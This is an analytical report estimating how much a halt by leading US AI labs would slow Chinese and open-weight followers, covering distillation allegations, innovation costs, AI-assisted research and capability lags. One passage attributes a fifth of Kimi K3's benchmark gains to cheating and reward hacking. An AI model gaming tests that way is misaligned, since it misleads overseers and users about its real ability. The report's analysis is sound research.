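| Channel | If the leaders' existing models stay on sale | If the leaders withdraw them |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues, but loses value as followers approach the level of those models | Stops, except for answers already collected and open-weight models |
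| Published or leaked methods | Old methods remain available, and few new ones appear | The same |
| Leaders' models as research tools | Continues, but the tools stop improving | Stops, and followers rely on their own models |
| Proof that a capability is within reach | Old proofs stand, and no new ones appear | The same |

Imitation would help followers less as they got closer to the halted models, though a model can sometimes surpass the one it was trained to imitate. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to distillation from Opus. The halted models would stay useful for longer as research tools. One that writes good training code would still help a follower that has caught up,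 until the follower's own model can write it equally well.

Public arguments about distillation are mostly about American companies cutting off access to their models while continuing to train, which is different from a halt. Even if distillation matters a great deal, a halt that left the models on sale would do little to reduce it in the first months.

A leader can also reduce what followers gain from its models without halting development, by restricting access to them. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

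### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). On the benchmarks that Moonshot published, it usually beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

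A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis had described Chinese laboratories as too short of compute to truly reach the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought it seemed impossible to explain K3's results "through distillation alone". SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, credited a small, very talented team with strong research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data. Moonshot has only about 300 employees. Patel also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot may have had more compute than people assumed.

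The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, was less surprised. He attributes many of the gains to the model's size and doubts that Moonshot can soon make another such jump. K3's preliminary score on the ECI fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, several months behind the leaders. K3 was therefore probably the product of a similar mix of copying and original work to earlier Chinese models.

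### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic first accused Chinese developers by name in February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. In September it described further campaigns and named seven developers.

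| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
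| SenseTime | none | no count |

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the answers for training. According to Just Security, OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

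When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. To switch so quickly, MiniMax must have thought the new model had something the previous one lacked. During a halt, followers would have no newer model to switch to.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, what other companies saw. But it competes with the developers it accuses, and it supports export controls, which look more effective if Chinese progress depends on American models. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the followers gained. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from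 American models, but it doesn't estimate how much.

Lambert converted the February figures into amounts of text by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (a token is a word or piece of a word), which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in supervised fine-tuning. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as much as Olmo 3 used. These companies evidently had enough text. Lambert thinks that using it to improve a model is a research problem in itself, because training on some models' answers unexpectedly makes the model being trained worse.

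### How much distillation adds

Lambert judged after K3's release that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". In his newsletter, Interconnects, he described K3 as the work of people solving many of the same problems as their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic. He gives his technical reasons in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Imitating a stronger model gives a follower a first version of a skill, but much work remains, including extensive reinforcement learning. Distillation accounts for less of the final performance as the share from reinforcement learning grows, and the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

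DeepSeek provides some evidence that followers could manage without American models. It trained one version of its R1 model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to start from, although the result was less efficient and a little odd. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* treats this as proof, and argues that followers are more often held up by a shortage of varied tasks and by unreliable ways of checking answers, both of which a follower has to solve for itself.

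Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's progress, but nowhere near all of it. He cites users who found that K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, about one time in ten by one user's count. This is decent evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but poor evidence of how much ability K3 gained from that text. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict text picks up common phrases along with everything else. If Moonshot was also forwarding customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some users who thought they were talking to Kimi may have been talking to Claude. Tests on the published weights would not have this problem.

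They also disagree about which Claude model was involved. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Mowshowitz suspects the same. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's account fits Lambert's view better. Anthropic says the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai.

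Gavin Leech, the researcher whose estimate *America First* relied on, gave the fullest breakdown. Mowshowitz reproduces it as an account of K3's outsized benchmark gains, not of its ability as a whole:

- 25% from training aimed at benchmarks;
- 20% from training aimed at common uses, and from shallow generalisation;
- 20% from cheating and reward hacking (earning credit without really doing the task);
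- 15% from distilling Claude;
- 10% from real gains in general ability;
- 10% from innovations that Western frontier models did not already have.

Of the 15 points for distillation, 3 come from imitating Claude's outputs and 12 come from using frontier models as judges, either to grade data that Moonshot had made itself or to pick the best of several attempts. Using models as judges is closer to using a research tool than to copying answers, and it could continue during a halt as long as companies kept selling access to those models.

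The 15% also understates how much distillation matters to real ability, because 65 of Leech's 100 points go to things that raise scores more than usefulness. Without them, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or about 43%. These are one person's guesses, but both sides could cite the same breakdown.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to get close to frontier ability severalfold, but not tenfold. If the saving is threefold, and if it works like extra research compute under Parrack's square-root rule, losing it would cut a follower's rate of progress by about 42% (1 − √⅓). That estimate is probably too high, because distillation saves little on the experiments that take up most of a developer's budget.

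These figures suggest that *d*, the share of followers' speed that comes from copying, is perhaps 15% to 45%. Followers that caught up with the halted leaders would then continue at 55% to 85% of their previous speed, before counting any loss from the other channels.

Experiments are less informative because researchers run them on small models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained an open model with about 3 billion parameters on worked answers from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the model scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the worked answers. On MATH, which is harder, the corresponding scores were 11% and between 12% and 16%. Training on worked answers can evidently help a great deal, but much less when the problems are far beyond the model's ability. K3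 has roughly 900 times as many parameters, so its gain could be quite different.

Distillation is probably most valuable when leaders have just opened up a new area. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead, where a follower could use their models' answers to get started. A halt would leave followers with fewer and fewer such areas.

Lambert expects little would change if American companies cut off access altogether. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the separate newsletter Interconnected, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most. Large companies have their own data, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's from video. Moonshot is an independent laboratory, so it might be among the worst affected.

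### Does weak cyber ability point to copying?

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together and published the results a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the strongest American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks.

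| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 tasks on real software flaws) | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI call the evaluation preliminary. They ran only a few tests on K3, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would have got less help from those models.

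K3 does much better than this on general coding, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced offensive requests, so a model trained largely on Claude's answers would have had few examples of that work to learn from. It could match the leaders on ordinary tasks but lack those offensive abilities.

This is plausible, but followers that copied nothing might well show the same weakness. Finding and exploiting software flaws takes long chains of reasoning, and less capable models tend to fail at those first. Moonshot may also have left cyber tasks out of its training data.

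Anthropic's own research also counts against the explanation. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about cybersecurity. If so, heavy distillation should have raised K3's cyber ability along with its other abilities, so a low cyber score is hardly a sign of heavy distillation.

GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI benchmark in computational biology, is a rough check on how much K3 learned from Fable. Fable refuses most of the benchmark's questions, so a model trained on Fable's outputs should also do poorly on them. K3 beat both Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on the benchmark, according to Mowshowitz. This isn't conclusive, because older Claude models may have answered more of the questions.

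K3 is also at the frontier in some areas, including web design and writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A developer short of chips has good reason to work on such code. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber ability of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. Uneven ability is therefore weak evidence either way about how much distillation helped. A better test would compare followers that had similar compute but distilled different amounts, and nobody seems to have the data for that.

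### Why catching up is cheaper even without copying

A follower that never saw a leader's outputs would still know which goals are achievable, so it could skip many dead ends. If a leader tries ten research directions at $100 million each and one works, it spends $1 billion. A follower that knows only which direction succeeded might spend $200 million reinventing the method, a fifth as much.

Waiting also reduces the compute a follower needs to match a leader's results. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind needs about 55% of the compute the leader needed. Some of that reduction comes from the leaders' published methods, but some comes from universities and other followers.

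Lambert thinks much of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency comes from concentrating on catching up, while American companies spend heavily on trying to make dramatic advances. Chinese developers have also had fewer customers to serve, so a larger share of their compute can go to training. That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release.

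Epoch AI doubts that these savings are enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. Followers who know what works still seem to have to find out how to do it, since MiniMax and Z.ai put most of their research spending into experiments. If a follower needs three months to train a model with a newly discovered method, the leaders will have advanced further by the time it finishes, though they would not during a halt.

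The advantage disappears once the follower catches up. Mowshowitz expects that moving from following to leading would be a huge, difficult and expensive change for Chinese developers, and would take a while even if the United States fully paused. Lambert is less sure. He thinks K3 should make people take more seriously the possibility that China could soon lead, though he expects American companies to stay ahead. They disagree largely about whether people who are good at catching up are also good at exploring. K3 cannot settle this, because Moonshot built it mainly by scaling up and refining known approaches.

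### What leaders take from followers

Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI notes that companies with a lot of compute can copy those with little, particularly when the followers publish their models, and that researchers move in both directions. DeepSeek published a more efficient way for models to handle long texts and a widely known method of reinforcement learning. K3's architecture draws partly on ideas from academics.

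Some American developers train their models on data generated by Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab, which is not a leader, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its first model, Inkling, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had released the model openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models this way.

A one-way measure of how much followers owe to leaders will be somewhat too high because it counts methods that followers helped invent. In a US-wide halt, followers would keep producing ideas, but the companies with the most compute would no longer test them at the largest scale. If only one leader stopped, its rivals could keep using everything the followers published, and so could the halted company once it resumed.

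## Where new training methods come from and what it takes to develop them

Once followers had caught up with the halted leaders, they would have nobody left to copy, and AI would advance only as fast as they could invent new methods. They might struggle because they lack the compute for experiments, or researchers and AI models as good as the leaders'. Public evidence about compute is fairly good, but evidence about researchers and models is thinner because the leading developers keep their newest methods secret.

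### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the documentation of both models and their predecessors to list 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had adopted. For each innovation, he used the original paper to calculate the total FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded how fast their hardware was.

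Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so the researchers could check them without training a whole model, though some needed hundreds of chips for a short time. The FLOP used for the other 27 varied enormously. The table shows five of them, with the cost of repeating the published experiments, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour as before.

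| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of nearly all current language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | about $90 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a transformer's main calculation by moving less data around the chip | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | about $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data | 1.1 × 10²³ | about $230,000 |
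| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory a model needs for long texts | 1.6 × 10²³ | about $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | about $850,000 |

Google's researchers trained the first transformers on one machine with eight chips, and a student could now pay for the same experiments. The newer methods cost thousands of times more. Excluding nine innovations that used almost no compute, Barnett finds that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing an innovation roughly doubled every year.

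He then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that such caps are unlikely by themselves to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubts that American export controls will slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for this work.

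If the growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Chinese companies own a thousand times that many chips. The compute would cost around $2 million at the same rates, which the larger followers could afford many times over.

Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations. Going by the researchers' affiliations, Google and DeepMind produced another seven, OpenAI one and Anthropic none. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepSeek account for most of the rest. Removing the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would shorten the list by less than a quarter, while removing the work of all American companies would shorten it by more than half.

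### What the list leaves out

Barnett could count only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration. If nine projects failed for every one that worked, the most expensive innovation in the table would cost about $8.5 million, which Z.ai could still have covered with the $216 million it spent on research compute. Barnett points out that researchers could also have used less compute if they had needed to economise.

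Checking that a method still works in a very large model often takes far more compute than inventing it. Only some of the papers included such checks, and Barnett does not count the compute other teams used for them afterwards. His list also excludes any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept to themselves since they stopped publishing most of their work. DeepSeek is credited with five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, but that share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

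The biggest gap in Barnett's figures may be that they leave out post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. Yet GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Barnett's figures therefore can't show what it took to develop some of the most valuable methods of the past two years. He suspected that post-training experiments needed less compute than pre-training ones at the time, but thought this might change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning.

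### Methods that pay off only in large models

A cheap experiment is useful only if its result holds at large scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into *compute-independent* ones, which help models of any size, and *compute-dependent* ones, which do little for small models or even harm them but help large ones a great deal. They measure each by its *compute-equivalent gain*:

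gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result

The estimated gain, based on published results, is 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of a model for each token. Both are compute-dependent. *Rotary position embeddings*, a way of encoding the order of words, and *layer normalisation*, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a manageable range, are compute-independent and yield only about 1.7 each.

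Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on two scaled-down copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and measured how soon each reached the unmodified model's final loss. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
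|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention saves time rather than FLOP, and cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320. The last two methods reduce the compute needed for long texts, but they hurt the smaller model badly and the larger one slightly. The researchers conclude that restricting hardware would probably slow progress but could not stop it, because people would keep finding compute-independent methods.

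The numbers seem to be weaker evidence for this than they first appear. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so it might be small in a model thousands of times larger. The compute-dependent methods never beat the unmodified model, and their benefit at scale is an extrapolation from two points. Full training would have taken about 600,000 steps, and Kimi K3 has about 25,000 times as many parameters as the larger test model.

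Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best evidence that inventing methods depends on large-scale compute. They started from an estimate that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they get:

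352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up. On this account, a developer with little compute gains much less from the same published methods than a leading developer does. A researcher with a small cluster could also discard a method that would have worked very well in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute could substantially slow both the discovery and the use of new methods.

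Both changes came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, but they suggest different things about what discovery requires. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already more than 20 times as efficient as its rivals when Google tried it on eight chips. Chinchilla supports the argument better. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had published the wrong rule for dividing compute, partly because they derived it from models that were too small, and DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to correct it. The 88% is also a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

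Data has a large effect too, and much of it is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's best public recipe and best public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download these collections, so a halt would not take them away. But Patel and Han warn that big models may gain less from carefully filtered text. They also think the main value of research on models was to make large amounts of compute usable, because training fails in new ways as models and clusters grow. Developers with the biggest clusters run into those failures first, so followers would have to solve them without the leaders' help as soon as they tried a run larger than any before.

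### From Mamba to Kimi Delta Attention

Mamba, a method published in December 2023 by Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton, shows how an idea can get from universities into large models without the leading developers. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, a calculation called *attention*, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. The summary can fill up, however, causing the model to lose details it needs later.

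Researchers in Switzerland had proposed a remedy in 2021, called DeltaNet. Its summary works like a table that stores values under keys. When a new value arrives for a key already in the table, the model first erases the old value instead of piling the new one on top. This was slow to train until Songlin Yang of MIT and colleagues found in 2024 how to spread the calculation across a chip. That December Yang and two Nvidia researchers combined the erasing with a feature of Mamba's successor, which can fade the whole summary when it becomes irrelevant. They called the result Gated DeltaNet. If *S* is the summary, *k* the key and *v* the value at step *t*, the update is:

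Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary is kept, and β sets how strongly the new entry overwrites the old one. Fixing α at 1 gives DeltaNet.

Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, with Yang as a co-author. It replaces the single α with a separate one for each part of the summary, so the model can drop one kind of information and keep another. Moonshot used it in three of every four layers, kept ordinary attention in the fourth, and tested the design in a model with 48 billion parameters. Alibaba had built Gated DeltaNet itself into a model a month earlier. Kimi K3, whose architecture draws partly on academic ideas, appeared about a year and a half after the Gated DeltaNet paper and came within several months of the leaders.

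No leading developer appears in this history, though Nvidia does. The academics worked on small models, and companies with much larger clusters had to show that the method still worked at larger scale. Moonshot and Alibaba could both do that, so a US-wide halt would have left this route open. However, this is only one successful example, and it concerns efficiency. OpenAI or Google may also have had something similar earlier and never published it.

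### What the leaders buy with their research budgets

In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research compute, excluding the final training runs of released models. That would pay for more than 5,000 projects as large as the largest on Barnett's list, while Z.ai's equivalent spending would pay for about 220. Some of the money went to artificial data and unreleased models, so neither company ran nearly that many experiments, but the ratio is a rough guide to how many more ideas a leading company can try at full size.

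The number of attempts matters more if good ideas are rare. If most methods that work are fairly easy to find, 220 attempts may produce nearly as much progress as 5,000. If progress depends on a few surprises like the transformer, the developer that makes more attempts is much more likely to find one.

Leading developers act as though their methods are worth hiding. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but declined to describe the advances publicly. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later studied Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that these confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers." In a halt,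 departing staff would carry some of these methods to followers, and the rest would stay secret unless somebody rediscovered them.

### When the leaders' models do the research

Since the beginning of 2026, the leading developers have also had AI research assistants that few others have. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Claude's share of the progress may differ a good deal from its share of the work, since it might have led the easier tasks.

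METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data about Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main findings. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If so, without that help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 2, which is 40% slower.

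The doubling is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other laboratories' models. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to a halt that covers Anthropic alone. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep the pace from rising further.

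The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's jump, since the models of 2024 were not good enough, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump came from the same technique a year later. If so, the leaders' models contribute less than METR thinks, and a company can roughly double its pace by adopting a method its rival had first. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

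OpenAI's pre-training has produced a similar dispute. In November its chief scientist published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

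AI assistance is one possible cause, but the commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that ordinary causes are enough. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, until a model released around March that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation but isn't certain of it. If gw is right, OpenAI's record is a small example of a compute overhang, since a developer that was stuck for two years caught up rapidly once it resumed progress.

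### How long followers would miss these models

If the leaders' models speed up their research, a halt could slow progress more than the earlier estimates suggest. Parrack put a leading American laboratory's research speed at about 1.9 times that of a Chinese counterpart with equally good models. If the American laboratory's own models have doubled its speed and the Chinese one has nothing comparable, the Chinese laboratory moves at about 26% of the American speed (1 ÷ 1.9 ÷ 2). In a US-wide halt, it would begin closing the gap at that speed if it could not use the halted models. In practice it would move faster, since it already has good models of its own and could probably get access to some American ones.

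But a follower that has caught up with the halted leaders has, almost by definition, a model about as good as theirs. It can use that model for research as they did, so its speed returns to about 53% of theirs. The shortage of good research assistants would therefore mainly lengthen the catch-up period. After that, the frontier would move at about half its speed when the halt began, which is still roughly as fast as the leaders moved before their models doubled the pace (0.53 × 2 ≈ 1.05).

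The leaders would have sped up without a halt, though. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. If the leaders kept speeding up, halting them would prevent more progress each month in absolute terms, even if followers were also getting faster.

The recovery also depends on models with the same overall score being equally useful for research, which they may not be. Kimi K3 matched leading models on some tasks but trailed them badly on others, and a follower could match the leaders on public benchmarks well before it could match them at designing experiments. Thousands of copies of a model proposing ideas are also of little use without compute to test them, and running the copies takes up the same chips. A follower short of compute would therefore gain less from an equally good model. None of this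 applies when one leader stops alone, because its closest rivals already have comparable models.

### As the compute needed falls

A long halt would also give small developers a chance. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he counts continued algorithmic progress among the trends that would be almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

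At 25% utilisation, 1,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while three models so far have been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A developer with 1,000 H100s could reproduce a 10²⁶ FLOP model after about three and a half years if the compute needed to match a given model falls 3-fold a year, or after 11 months if it falls 60-fold a year.

Small developers would probably have to wait longer than this. Methods might improve more slowly without the leaders, and most of the estimates describe progress near the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at very small scales, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have become only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. A developer with 1,000 H100s is far above that scale, but it would still benefit less from new methods than a leader would.

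A threshold halt would still let the leading companies develop new training methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the drawbacks of limits that companies would set by pretraining loss. This measure ignores reinforcement learning, so companies could put more effort into that. Lorica notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Roughly half of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list would have fitted under a very low ceiling.

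Barnett concludes that a government trying to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. He thinks this might be feasible because fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a country could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. AI systems that could do the research themselves would remove that advantage. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a follower published the weights of a model that could do AI research, groups far too small to train one could use it to work on new methods.

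## How far behind the followers are and how much delay that implies

If the leaders stopped, how long the frontier stood still would depend on how far behind the followers were and how fast they moved. Estimates of that gap in 2026 range from about six weeks to about eleven months. The blogger scaling01 got both figures for the same model, Kimi K3, by measuring different things.

### Months, points and percentages

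Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap was probably between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model to score close to it. The shortest was probably between OpenAI's first reasoning models and DeepSeek's R1.

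The ECI relies on item response theory, which testing experts use to compare people who took different exams. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that point. A model's ECI score is the ability that best predicts all its results. Other indexes average benchmarks with hand-picked weights. In one of these, the Artificial Analysis Index, agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight. scaling01 found Kimi K3 about six weeks behind on that index, while it was about five months behind on the ECI.

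Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which have lately been Chinese, lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. It also found an average gap of 8 ECI points in 2026, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year. The leaders were moving faster than usual that spring, which explains some of the difference between the two figures. Some may also come from averaging, since a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release.

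Lags in a single skill can be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind. But followers would need to do long research tasks to replace the leaders, so the longer lag may be more relevant to a halt.

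The estimated lag has since grown slightly, or a change in method has made it look longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Aspen Digital quotes a similar view from XBOW, a company that uses AI to test security. XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year sooner.

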